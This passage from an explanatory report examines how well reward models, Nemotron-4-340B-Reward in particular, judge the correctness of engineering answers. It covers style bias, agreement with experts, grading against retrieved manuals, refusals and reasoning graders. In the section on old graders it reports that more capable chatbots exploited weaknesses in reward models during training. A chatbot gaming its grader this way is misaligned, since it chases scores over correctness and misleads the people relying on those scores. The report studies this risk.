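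Nemotron-4-340B-Reward may well be lenient in the same way, since it has no correct value to compare with an invented one. But the 11 graders in this study were general language models, all from 2025 or earlier, so we can't assume that a reward model's errors would be the same size.

### A reward model and railway regulations

In *ExpertGenQA*, Shahgir, Lim and colleagues (2025) aimed to generate realistic questions about US railway regulations for training a search tool. They graded the questions with a reward model from the same family as Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The results show how much the wording of a specialist text can affect the score, but not how often the model would accept a wrong answer, because it didn't grade answers.

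The researchers collected 43 documents, totaling 1,158 pages, from the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety. They took 147 expert-written question-answer pairs from the FAQ sections. In one example, an employee with minor muscle pain can still do her whole job, but her employer limits her duties as a precaution. The question is whether this counts as a restricted work case, which affects how the railroad reports it.

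GPT-4o then generated thousands of new questions by three methods:

- MDCure, an existing method, used templates and no expert questions.
- Few-shot prompting gave GPT-4o ten randomly chosen expert questions as examples.
- ExpertGenQA gave it ten expert questions of the same style, such as scenarios or requests for a definition, and asked for a new question about each topic in a passage.

The researchers scored the questions with NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which returns one overall score and no separate correctness score. They gave it a passage from the regulations and a request to write a question about it, with the question to be scored as the assistant's reply. They also asked GPT-4o to rephrase the synthetic questions to sound like the experts' questions without changing the meaning, then scored the new versions with the reward model.

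Rephrasing the questions raised their rewards sharply, and the rephrased questions scored higher than expert-written ones. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model also gave much higher scores after rephrasing. Shahgir and colleagues reported these rewards only as box plots, so the exact size of the effect is unclear.

The increase in score after rephrasing is stronger evidence of style bias than the score gap between the experts' and the synthetic questions. Rephrasing left the passage and the request unchanged, so if GPT-4o kept the meaning as instructed, only the wording can explain the higher score. The experts' questions mostly concerned different passages from the synthetic ones, and NVIDIA warns that this model's scores are not comparable across prompts, so some of the gap could come from the passages.

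To measure how useful the questions were, the researchers trained a copy of a small search model on each set. They then tested how often it found the right passage for the experts' questions:

| Training questions | Number | Right passage ranked first | Right passage in top five | Lowest reward among ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.96% | 55.73% | – |
| MDCure | 8,030 | 27.60% | 53.65% | −8.67 |
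| Few-shot | 3,658 | 31.11% | 60.50% | −7.87 |
| ExpertGenQA | 7,140 | 36.98% | 77.08% | −7.75 |

Shahgir and colleagues report that the questions' rewards did not reflect these differences in usefulness. GPT-4o was no better as a judge. It gave all the sets similar marks and rated the few-shot questions above the experts' on all six criteria.

The search test is also an imperfect standard. Few-shot prompting and ExpertGenQA drew their examples from the same 147 expert questions later used for testing. The researchers removed near-duplicates, but the two methods' remaining questions could still resemble the test questions more closely than MDCure's did. The test is also small enough that the 3.5-point gap between MDCure and few-shot prompting could be due to chance.

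The last column of the table comes from a further test in which the reward model did score answers, but only to help assess the quality of the questions. A language model wrote ten answers to each question, and the researchers averaged the lowest reward from each group of ten. These averages put the three methods in the same order as the search test. With only three methods, that would happen by chance one time in six. The test also did not measure whether the answers were correct, only their rewards and lengths.

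The rephrasing result is consistent with the style bias that Nemotron-4-340B-Reward showed on RM-Bench. It suggests that a team grading engineering answers shouldn't compare reward scores across writers without accounting for style. A chatbot's polished paragraph and an engineer's site note may get different scores even if their technical content is the same.

### What scientists think of research ideas

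*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that tested whether reward models can predict expert judgement in science. The team invited researchers behind 121,640 recent preprints to judge hypotheses that language models had generated from the research problems in those papers. The preprints covered biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, but not engineering. Each of the 6,749 scientists who took part rated up to five hypotheses related to their own paper for feasibility, probability of being true and novelty, among other things.

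Bao and colleagues turned the ratings into pairs in which the same scientist had rated one hypothesis higher than another. They held back 5,000 pairs for testing and measured how often each grader preferred the same hypothesis as the scientist:

| Grader | Feasibility | Probability | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 53% | 55% | 49% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, as LLM judge | 41% | 55% | 43% |
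| Reward model trained on biologists' ratings | 62% | 67% | 69% |
| Reward model trained on social scientists' ratings | 62% | 67% | 64% |

The Skywork model did best of the three top RewardBench reward models tested. An accuracy of 55% over thousands of pairs probably reflects some real ability to predict scientists' judgement, but it is far too low for grading individual ideas. The LLM judge could score below 50% because it often gave both hypotheses nearly the same middling mark, and ties didn't count as correct predictions.

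The expert-trained models started from a general language model with 14 billion parameters and learned from the scientists' preferences. Their results show that a reward model can learn patterns in expert judgement, even if models trained on general preferences have missed them. This is encouraging for engineering, though few teams could collect ratings from thousands of specialists. Expert ratings also don't guarantee a focus on correctness. NVIDIA's reward model trained on software engineers' preferences still had a strong style bias on RM-Bench.

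Bao and colleagues found that reviewers of conference papers agreed 61% of the time on which of two submissions was better, slightly below the biology model's 62% to 69%. This is only a rough benchmark, because the reviewers were different people from the scientists in the survey and judged whole papers instead of short hypotheses. The model's higher figure doesn't mean it is a better judge than a scientist, because a model trained on many people's ratings can learn what they have in common, while any two reviewers also differ for personal reasons.

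All these figures concern research judgement, not factual correctness. Nobody yet knew whether most of the hypotheses were true, so the scientists could only estimate how likely they were. The scientists were also biased towards hypotheses that resembled their own ideas, which they rated as more probable and feasible. A reward model trained on such ratings may learn to score familiar ideas higher. A reward model for engineering answers could similarly learn to give higher scores to the methods its raters use at work, even when an unfamiliar method meets the standard equally well.

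### Helpful but wrong

A team comparing reward scores with expert ratings also has to decide what the experts should rate. In mathematics, an expert can find an answer useful and still know it is wrong. In *Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked people with a range of mathematical experience to prove undergraduate-level theorems with help from a chatbot, and to rate each of its replies from 0 to 6 for mathematical correctness and for helpfulness.

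One reply got a 2 for correctness, meaning it had several critical errors, and a 4 for helpfulness. It outlined a correct proof and mentioned the rank-nullity theorem, a linear algebra result that could help complete the proof. The participant could use these parts and discard the rest. Other replies were completely correct but only moderately helpful, for example because they were too long.

The two ratings still tended to rise and fall together, so these cases were exceptions. The chatbots, the best of which was GPT-4, were also much weaker at mathematics than those of 2026. But better mathematics doesn't remove the difference between the two qualities, because the same reply can help a person who checks it and mislead someone who doesn't.

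The bolt example shows how this could affect engineering answers. Suppose the answer recommends the right tool and a star pattern but gives the torque as 58 N·m instead of 85. An engineer who always takes torque values from the manual might give it 3 out of 4 for helpfulness but only 1 for correctness. A technician who tightens the bolts to the stated value needs the correctness score.

Nemotron-4-340B-Reward has had little opportunity to learn the difference between helpfulness and correctness, because the marks for the two in HelpSteer2 were usually close. If a team asks its engineers only which answer they prefer, high agreement with the reward model may mean that the engineers prefer answers with a good outline and the model scores those answers highly. It doesn't establish that the model lowers the score when the torque is wrong.

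### Which experts should set the standard?

Even experts who use the same criteria can disagree about an answer. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied how an LLM judge's agreement with experts depends on how well those experts know the subject. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored long reports on computer science research questions for relevance, completeness and how well their citations supported their claims.

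The researchers hired five experts, four of whom had PhDs. They first had two of the experts rank the reports for each of a random set of benchmark questions. The two experts agreed on 55.0% of the pairs of reports. They could also declare a tie, and a tie by only one of them counted as a disagreement, so this agreement is better than it may seem. The LLM judge's overall scores agreed with the experts' preferences on 51.6% of the pairs, close to the agreement between the experts.

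The researchers then compared two levels of expertise. In the "near-expert" test, four of the experts chose existing questions within or close to their field. In the "deep-expert" test, all five wrote new questions on topics they knew intimately, often from their own research, and judged the reports that answered them. The table shows the LLM judge's agreement with the experts in each test. In every row but the first, the experts rated the same quality that the judge had scored.

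| What the experts judged | Near experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Average of the four ratings below | 66.7% | 58.7% |
| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Completeness | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Whether the citations were relevant to the claims | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Whether the claims had full support | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge agrees more closely with near experts than with deep experts. This is plausible because a near expert may judge a report by what is generally known in the field, which a language model has also learned, while a deep expert may know of a study the report omits or an exception that few texts mention.

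However, the evidence for this is weak. The near-expert results come from only 60 pairs and the deep-expert results from 75, so chance could easily produce an eight-point gap. The two groups also judged different questions, and one of the systems that wrote their reports was different. On relevance, the judge agreed more often with the deep experts, contrary to the overall pattern.

In a follow-up test, experts who had disagreed with the judge about whether a passage was relevant saw the judge's reasons and could reconsider. Near experts adopted the judge's answer more often than deep experts, who more often called the difference a matter of opinion. An engineer who sees the reward score before marking an answer might defer to it in the same way, which would make reward scores appear to agree with expert judgement more than they do.

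Some of the original disagreement arose because the experts and the judge assessed different claims. When Hwang and colleagues had both assess the same claims, agreement rose to 69% on whether a claim had full support and 75% on whether its citations were relevant. Where they still disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient, as in the energy study. The same problem could go unnoticed when a long engineering answer gets a single mark, because the engineer may have marked it down for a wrong load while the reward model scored its explanation of the method.

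The right expert to grade an engineering answer depends on the question. Any careful engineer can look up the maximum slope for a shallow trench in Type C soil, so an office engineer's mark is a reasonable standard for that answer. It may not be for a trench beside heavy machinery or deeper than 20 feet, where OSHA requires specific qualified people to determine the slope.

Even experts in the relevant field disagree on some questions, such as the fire-safety questions that Qiu and colleagues had to drop. If one fire engineer accepts an answer and another rejects it, a reward score can match only one of them, and the match doesn't show which engineer interpreted the code correctly.

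## What if the right answer depends on a manual, a standard or a drawing?

If the right answer depends on a document the reward model hasn't seen, its score can't show whether the answer is right. Supplying the relevant text with the question makes a check possible, but general reward models often use that text poorly. When the text didn't contain the answer, four well-known models scored an invented answer above a proper refusal in 69% to 92% of cases. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward accepts only text, so it can't check an answer against a drawing.

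### One pump, two plants

Suppose a technician asks a plant's chatbot how often to regrease the motor bearings on pump P-204. A general handbook gives 4,000 running hours for a motor of that size. The plant's own manual gives 1,000 hours, because crews hose down the area around the pump, and at this plant the manual overrides the handbook. The chatbot might give any of these answers:

- "Every 4,000 running hours", with sensible advice about cleaning the grease fittings first.
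- "Every 1,000 running hours."
- "The interval depends on the plant's manual, which I don't have."

If the team submits only the question and the answer, the reward model has to rely on general knowledge, which favours 4,000 hours. A second plant might also have a pump called P-204, but in a dry room and with a manual that gives 4,000 hours. The reward model would receive the same text from both plants and return the same scores, so the interval it scores higher would be wrong at one of them.

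This limit applies to any grader that sees only the question q and the answer. If P(v | q) is the share of plants where v is the right value, the best accuracy it can reach in picking the right value is

$$\max_v P(v \mid q)$$

If 80% of plants follow the handbook, a grader that always favours 4,000 hours is right 80% of the time. No grader can do better without more information, even with a larger network or better raters.

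The problem can arise even if the chatbot has the manual. The chatbot may look up the interval and correctly answer 1,000 hours, but if the grading script sends the reward model only the technician's question and the final answer, the right answer looks like a mistake. To avoid this, the team has to save the passages the chatbot used and include them in the reward model's prompt.

If the prompt includes the manual's text, the reward model can check the answer against it. The model still has to find the line for P-204, avoid the line for P-205 and give the manual priority over the handbook. The third answer was reasonable when the manual was missing, but whoever gives it now has failed to read the manual.

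The interval might instead appear only as a symbol on a lubrication drawing. Software that extracts the manual's text may then return only "P-204: see drawing L-07". The prompt seems to include the source, but the interval is missing, so the reward model can't check it any better than it could without the manual.

### Old editions and unstated units

Standards change, but the base model's training text ends in June 2023. If a committee changed a limit in 2025, the reward model could only have learned the old one. Even if the limit changed shortly before the cutoff, the many web pages quoting the old limit may outweigh the few quoting the new one.

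Giving the grader a standard helps only if it is the right edition. An answer can match a superseded passage and still be wrong, and the passage may not show that a newer one exists. The newest edition isn't always the right one, because a contract may name an older one. The prompt therefore needs to include the edition and date of each passage, and the question needs to make clear which edition applies.

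Units cause a similar problem when a document defines them far from where it uses them. Suppose page 2 of a manual states that all pressures are gauge pressures, measured relative to the atmosphere, and page 60 gives a relief valve setting of 6 bar. An answer of "about 7 bar absolute" is right, while "6 bar absolute" is about 1 bar too low. A reward model that receives only page 60 could easily score the wrong answer higher, because that answer has the same number as the page.

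### How retrieval works, and how much fits

Many company chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches passages before it answers. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *EKRAG*, describe a typical version, which they tested on NVIDIA's company documents:

1. Software cuts the documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each one into a vector.
2. When a question arrives, the model turns it into a vector too, and the system finds the passages with the most similar vectors.
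3. A second model reads the question together with each of these passages and reorders them by relevance.
4. The system puts the top passages and the question into a prompt, and a language model writes the answer.

An LLM judge scored the answers against reference answers for correctness, with a maximum score of 1. The average score was 0.630 without passages, 0.902 with one and 0.945 with five. Ten passages gave no further gain.

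Retrieval can also fetch the wrong text. The best set-up had a recall of 78.7% for its top five passages, so it missed about a fifth of the relevant material. If the system fetches the page for P-205 and the team passes it to the reward model, both the chatbot and its grader work from the wrong page. An answer that copies the interval for P-205 may get a high score.

Nemotron-4-340B-Reward has little room for passages. Five passages of 800 tokens, each about a page long, take up 4,000 of its 4,096 tokens. That leaves 96 tokens, or about 70 words, for the question and answer together, but the average answer in HelpSteer2 would need roughly 370 tokens. Four passages leave 896 tokens, which is enough for a short question and an average answer.

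Cutting the passages to 200 tokens makes room for more of them, but also makes it more likely that a value and its conditions end up in different passages. NVIDIA sets the same limit of 4,096 tokens for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. A generative reward model that NVIDIA (2026) released in June takes up to a million tokens, but still only text.

A higher limit doesn't ensure that a grader uses everything in the prompt. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested four generative graders with 8 or 70 billion parameters on pairs of answers about texts of up to 128,000 tokens. With less than 1,000 tokens of text, most did well, and one was almost always right on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four scored below 50%.

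Tang and colleagues found that the graders often ignored the text, but some of those errors came from breaking the required output format or giving reasons that contradicted their verdicts, rather than from misjudging the answers. One grader scored 0% on its longest reasoning tasks, which is hard to explain by guessing. A model like Nemotron-4-340B-Reward always returns a number, so it can't fail through bad formatting, but it could still ignore the text. Its training prompts were short on average, so it was probably given little training in checking answers against long passages.

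Training on long texts improved four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but they still chose the better answer to questions about long documents in only 52% to 63% of pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 65%.

### RAG-RewardBench and RAG-Reward

*RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) is the first benchmark of reward models for answers based on retrieved text. The researchers took questions from 18 datasets, fetched passages with six search methods, including Google Search, and had 24 language models write answers. Four commercial language models then scored the answers. The researchers dropped prompts on which the four sets of scores disagreed and formed 1,485 pairs of answers whose average scores differed by one to two points on a five-point scale. In a sample of 300 pairs, the labels correlated with human judgements at 0.84.

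They tested 45 graders. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward was not among them, but its successor was. The table compares it with the best grader and with GPT-4o as an LLM judge:

| Subset | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness | 85.9% | 72.9% | 75.2% |
| Reasoning across several documents | 77.1% | 66.0% | 68.1% |
| Sentence-level citations | 68.1% | 58.2% | 64.4% |
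| General harmlessness | 91.6% | 70.3% | 64.2% |
| Declining when the source is insufficient | 74.2% | 84.8% | 72.6% |
| Conflicting documents | 83.2% | 84.8% | 72.3% |
| **Overall** | **78.3%** | **70.8%** | **69.2%** |

Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward scored more than 23 points lower on this benchmark than the 94.1% it had reached on RewardBench. Its weakest subset was citations, where the pairs test whether a grader detects a missing, excessive or wrong reference in a single sentence. An engineer tracing a torque value to a clause in a standard depends on correct references.

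*RAG-Reward* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) covers three tasks: answering questions from web pages, describing restaurants from structured records, and summarising news articles. OpenAI's o3-mini compared pairs of answers on unsupported claims, completeness, length and, for the web questions, references to the source. The first two counted most. Human annotators agreed with o3-mini's choices 81% of the time.

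Ten existing reward models matched o3-mini's choice in 68.7% to 75.9% of the 1,500 test pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues trained on 35,000 similar pairs reached 84.3%. Some of that lead must come from learning o3-mini's particular preferences, since o3-mini labelled both the training and test pairs.

The two projects also have different rules for false or surprising sources. For the conflict pairs in RAG-RewardBench, GPT-4o wrote documents containing false facts, and the better answer is the one that sticks to the truth. RAG-Reward requires an answer to follow the source even if the source contradicts what the model learned in training. The pump question needs RAG-Reward's rule. A manual that gives 1,000 hours looks much like one of GPT-4o's false documents to a grader that has learned 4,000 hours from handbooks. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward's 84.8% on conflicting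 documents is therefore no evidence that it would favor a plant's manual over a handbook.

### Does the source affect the score?

Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, in *RAGferee* (2025), tested whether graders need the passages in RAG-RewardBench by rerunning the benchmark without them. Four general reward models lost only 3 to 5 points, and the best of them still chose the better answer in 70.0% of pairs. Four models that Coman and colleagues had trained to use sources improved by 3 to 8 points without the passages. The researchers conclude that the benchmark may mostly measure general preferences.

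That reading is plausible, but the result may have other causes. Many of the questions concern public facts, which a large model may have learned in training, so it may not need the passages. Coman and colleagues also had a reason to look for faults in the benchmark, because their models did worse on it than the general ones. And scores on RAG-RewardBench do help predict how well a model picks answers. When Jin and colleagues used seven reward models to pick the best of 32 answers to questions that span several documents, the models with higher scores on that part of the benchmark improved the answers more (an average correlation of 0.80). For a proprietary manual, though, good results on public facts are weak evidence, because the grader can't have learned the right value in training.

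### Refusing when the source lacks the answer

A chatbot that can't find the greasing interval in the manual should say so. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether graders reward this. Its benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, has 2,000 pairs of answers. A grader should check, in order of priority, whether a refusal is appropriate, whether the answer agrees with the source, whether it is complete, and whether it is concise.

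For some of the refusal pairs, the source does not contain the answer. A language model wrote a refusal, which is right, and an invented answer, which is wrong. In other pairs the source does contain the answer, so the refusal is wrong. Coman and colleagues ran reward models on both kinds, and the table adds the results of Jin and colleagues for the same models:

| Grader | Source lacks the answer, RAG-RewardBench | Source lacks the answer, ContextualJudgeBench | Source has the answer, ContextualJudgeBench |
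|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 66.4% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 71.4% | 31.2% | 84.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 70.5% | 8.0% | 92.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 82.9% | 23.2% | 88.8% |
| Mistral-Nemo-RAGferee, trained to use sources | – | 82.8% | 92.0% |

The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored the attempted answer above the refusal almost as often when the source lacked the answer (92.0% of the time) as when the source contained it (92.8%). If the fetched pages had no interval for P-204, this model would very likely score a confident "every 4,000 hours" above a refusal.

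The figures on RAG-RewardBench are much higher, probably because of how the researchers built the pairs. Its answers came from ordinary chatbots, which often explain what is missing or offer related information, and a grader can reward that as helpful. The refusals in ContextualJudgeBench were written for the test, and each is paired with a complete, fluent answer that is made up. A team that wants its chatbot to refuse properly should therefore test the grader on the chatbot's own refusals.

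A bias towards long answers may contribute, since refusals are usually short, but it can't be the whole cause. In the question-answering pairs about conciseness, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model chose the more concise answer 52.5% of the time, so it had no strong bias towards length there. Coman and colleagues point instead to training data with few examples of good refusals.

LLM judges had trouble with ContextualJudgeBench too. The best in Xu and colleagues' study, OpenAI's o1, was right on 55.3% of all pairs. Each pair was shown in both orders, and a judge got credit only if it chose the better answer both times. Guessing would therefore give 25%, and the figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table.

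### Training a reward model to use sources

Most of this weakness comes from training, and a fairly small dataset can reduce it. Coman and colleagues started with questions people had typed into a search engine. Several language models answered them from retrieved documents, and another model labelled each answer for relevance, agreement with the documents and proper refusal. The researchers created questions that needed a refusal by using cases where a document containing part of the answer was unavailable.

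They trained models with 7 to 24 billion parameters on 4,000 pairs. The best one scored 75.2% overall on ContextualJudgeBench, compared with 59.7% for the best general reward model they tested. When they repeated the training without the documents, accuracy fell to between 52% and 57%, so the gain depended on having the documents in the training data.

These models still made mistakes when given the source. When both answers to a question were attempts and only one agreed with the source, they chose the wrong one in 13% to 17% of pairs. They were hardly better than the general models at recognising the more complete answer. No human checked the training labels, so the labelling model's errors could have carried over into these models.

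Law is closer to engineering standards than web search is, because the answer often depends on the exact wording of a rule. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) used 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Each prompt had ten passages, which either included or left out the one with the answer. Training on these prompts and on general pairs increased how often Ministral-8B, a small language model, scored a proper refusal above the competing answer on ContextualJudgeBench, from 30% to 78%.

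The researchers then tested whether this training would help with American law. One model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about housing statutes rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, it had answered "yes" almost every time. On bar exam questions, which require more legal reasoning, it gained only 4.3 points, which could be due to chance. Two other models gained less than three points on either test. A grader trained on one company's manuals might work on another's, but a team would have to test it on those manuals.

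Franzone and colleagues also reviewed 40 of the trained model's remaining errors on ContextualJudgeBench. In 55% of them, the model scored an answer that gave only the conclusion above one that included the exceptions and qualifications. In the trench example, a model making this error would score an answer that gives the slope but omits the 20-foot limit above one that includes both, even with the OSHA table in the prompt.

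### Tables, figures and drawings

Tables can work well as text if every value keeps its label. The restaurant records in RAG-Reward kept their labels, with entries such as "DogsAllowed: False", and the model trained by Zhang and colleagues was more accurate on them (87.6%) than on web questions (81.4%). Nine of the ten existing reward models also did better on the records.

Engineering tables often lose their labels when software extracts them from a PDF. A row in a lubrication table might become "P-204 1,000 8,000", which doesn't show which number is the greasing interval and which is the oil change interval. Rewriting the row as "Equipment: P-204; motor bearing grease: 1,000 h; gearbox oil: 8,000 h" fixes this. Footnotes also need to be preserved, since a note such as "halve in wet areas" can change the right answer.

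A person or model must first describe the relevant content of a figure or drawing in words. This can help a system that answers questions, as it seemed to do in the racing-car study by Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues. But a text-only grader receives only the description, not the drawing. If the description misstates a 34 mm clearance as 84 mm, the reward model may give the highest score to an answer that repeats the mistake.

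A description written before anyone asks a question can also leave out the detail needed to answer it. For example, the right answer to a question about a piping diagram may depend on whether two lines join or only cross. If the description leaves this out, the correctness score is no evidence of whether the answer is right.

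## Which other ways of grading do better on engineering answers?

The most reliable ways to grade an engineering answer compare it with something outside the grader, such as a calculation, a simulation or an answer an engineer has approved. Newer reward models that reason before scoring also catch more errors than Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, but the best evidence for this comes from mathematics. These models still can't check answers against a limit that appears only in a company's own documents.

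NVIDIA has marked its hosted version of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward as deprecated and asks users to move to another model. Teams that want to keep using it will have to run it on their own hardware, which takes 16 data-centre GPUs.

### Why an old grader struggles with new answers

Nemotron-4-340B-Reward is built on a base model from 2024, and chatbots from late 2026 can do much harder technical work. This puts the grader at a disadvantage, because models tend to grade best on questions they could have answered themselves.

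*Confidence as a Reward* (2025) found a correlation of 0.83 between eight open models' mathematics scores and their accuracy at grading mathematics answers. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that individual models also graded other models' answers more accurately on questions they had answered correctly themselves. Difficulty may explain part of this, since questions that are easier to answer are also easier to grade.

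In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model compared two answers from a smaller model, only one of which had benefited from a user's feedback. The large model preferred the answer that had benefited from feedback 87.7% of the time on queries where the large model could improve a flawed answer without help, but only 72.2% of the time on queries where it couldn't.

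NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a related problem in training, where larger and more capable chatbots increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially a smaller or less capable one. The same could happen to a team that tunes its chatbot on reward scores or always picks the highest-scoring of many drafts. It is less of a concern when the team only grades finished answers, because the chatbot has not adapted to the grader.

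A grader doesn't have to be as new as the models it grades. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used judges from one half-year to assess models from the next, and its predictions hardly depended on which of the three strongest judges it used. But those judges were only about six months older than the models they assessed, while Nemotron-4-340B-Reward is two and a half years old. They also helped to estimate a model's overall ability, which is easier than deciding whether one answer is right.

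### Better-qualified raters

One remedy is to train a reward model on ratings from people who know the subject. HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of 40,476 pairs of answers that Wang and colleagues released in March 2025, includes 4,918 pairs on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Three to five raters compared each STEM pair. They needed a degree in a relevant subject and could search the internet but not use language models.

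The new data improved results on JudgeBench, which tests whether a grader can tell correct answers from incorrect ones in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. A model trained on the general, STEM and code pairs chose the correct answer 73.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from the raters' qualifications. Leaving the STEM pairs out of the full dataset lowered accuracy on RM-Bench's mathematics from 82.7% to 75.8%, but leaving out the general pairs lowered it slightly more. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, a model trained only on the STEM pairs scored 63.0%, while one trained on HelpSteer2 preferences scored 66.9%. A few thousand preferences can teach a model which faults matter, as the models trained on scientists' preferences also suggest, but they probably can't teach it many technical facts,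 no matter who the raters are.

These reward models also learned from comparisons, so they can't support a fixed pass mark.

### Reasoning before scoring

A generative reward model can redo a calculation before it gives a verdict. To train one, *LIBRA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected language models' attempts at mathematics problems with known answers and labelled each attempt right or wrong. It then trained a 32-billion-parameter model to reason about each attempt without seeing the known answer, rewarding it when its verdict matched the label.

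The test has 3,740 attempts at 204 hard problems. Half of the attempts are correct, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The grader sees one attempt at a time and has to accept or reject it, which is closer to grading engineering answers than choosing between two attempts is.

| Grader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AceMath-72B-RM, the best scalar reward model | 66.6% |
| GPT-4.1, the best LLM judge that does not reason at length | 69.1% |
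| DeepSeek-R1, an LLM judge that reasons at length | 78.8% |
| Libra-RM-32B-MATH | 81.7% |

The comparison gives the scalar models an advantage, because the researchers set each one's pass mark to maximise its accuracy on the test itself. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward was not in this test, but Zhou and colleagues list its result on PPE Correctness, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with incorrect ones. It chose the correct answer 60.8% of the time, while the general version of their own model did so 77.3% of the time.

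Wrong attempts were harder to recognise than right ones. Libra-RM-32B-MATH accepted 473 of the 1,870 wrong attempts (25%) and rejected 208 of the 1,870 right ones (11%). If it had the same error rates on 100 engineering answers, ten of them wrong, it would accept about 80 right answers and two or three wrong ones. An engineer would then have to check only the 17 or 18 it rejected, which would save a lot of work but leave the accepted wrong answers unchecked.

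Graders could make more errors on engineering questions than on competition problems, because a competition problem contains everything needed to solve it, while an engineering question may depend on a document the grader hasn't seen.

NVIDIA's recent grader is also generative. The company released it in June 2026 with Nemotron 3 Ultra, the 550-billion-parameter language model it is based on. According to NVIDIA, earlier generative reward models were harder to exploit but still had substantial failures, so the company built a larger one with more training data. The new grader isn't a direct replacement for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. According to its model card, it compares two answers and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, then gives a ranking score from 1 to 6 to show which is better and by how much. It doesn't score correctness separately, and it needs at least eight of NVIDIA's recent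 data-centre GPUs or 16 older H100s.

### Right choice, wrong reasons

A generative grader's written reasons show a team what the grader looked at, but it can reach a correct verdict without finding the error. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons of 19 language models with those of the human raters behind HelpSteer3. The study split the human explanations into separate points, had each model list its five main reasons, and used another language model to count how many of the human points appeared in the list. The best models matched only about 40% of the human points.

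OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini chose the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the human reasons. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips, and both models chose the right set. o3 found that the other set broke the limit and left out the product's name. o3-mini credited the emojis and the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking whether the heading was true. A grader that judged engineering answers this way would favour an answer containing the words "units checked" over one with the right units.

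Training a grader only on whether its verdicts were right made its reasons worse. Their match with human reasons fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding good reasons as well raised the match to 0.37. It also raised the larger model's accuracy on JudgeBench to 82.0%, from 75.7% with verdict-only training.

A low match doesn't always mean bad reasoning, because the human raters may have missed a fault that the model found, and some of their reasons concerned style. Still, a team that uses a generative grader should read some of its reasons, including those for correct verdicts.

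### Giving the grader a principle

Some reward models accept a written instruction, called a principle, along with the answers. A team could ask the grader to put technical accuracy first and ignore length. NVIDIA's 2026 grader, for example, can take several principles and score the answers on each one before giving an overall judgement. It judges general helpfulness if it receives no principles.

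*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) found that graders became barely more accurate when they used principles they had written themselves, but clearly more accurate with a filtered set. On RewardBench's Chat-Hard pairs, one grader scored 64.0% with its own principles and 68.0% with the filtered ones. However, the filtered set was made by keeping the principles that led to the right verdict. A team grading new answers doesn't know the right verdicts yet, so it would have to choose principles using older answers whose verdicts are known, and might gain less.

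Small changes in a principle's wording may affect the scores, but *RewardAnything* (2025), which introduced an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind, does not establish how much. Following a principle also doesn't make a weak grader strong. The 2026 study by Wang and colleagues lists JudgeBench scores of 62.6% for RewardAnything and 81.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model that also uses principles.

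A principle such as "The deflection limit is span/500" gives the grader a fact to check the answer against, so it doesn't need to know the limit already, whereas "Prefer technically accurate answers" adds no facts. NVIDIA's example also supplies a fact. The question is about the weather in Los Angeles, and the principle requires the answer to admit that the model has no real-time data.

### Rubrics from experts

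A rubric lists the criteria an answer must meet, and the grader marks each one separately. This can prevent a good explanation from hiding a wrong value, but only if the value is on the list.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *SEMIKONG*, developed criteria for grading answers about semiconductor manufacturing, mainly etching. Experts scored answers from language models and explained their scores. Machine-learning researchers then turned the explanations into six criteria for an LLM judge:

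- clear and direct language
- practical steps that the reader can use at once
- brevity
- logical order
- the tone of one engineer advising another
- well-chosen examples and specific detail

None of the six criteria measures whether the answer is correct. An answer with the wrong gas pressure could get full marks on all of them, although the experts who wrote the explanations could have spotted the error. The researchers expect LLM judges using such criteria to agree closely with experts, but they don't report measuring this. Their 70-billion-parameter model's total score also varied between comparisons, from 24.02 against open models to 22.65 against commercial ones. That 1.37-point difference is larger than the model's 0.49-point lead over the best commercial model.

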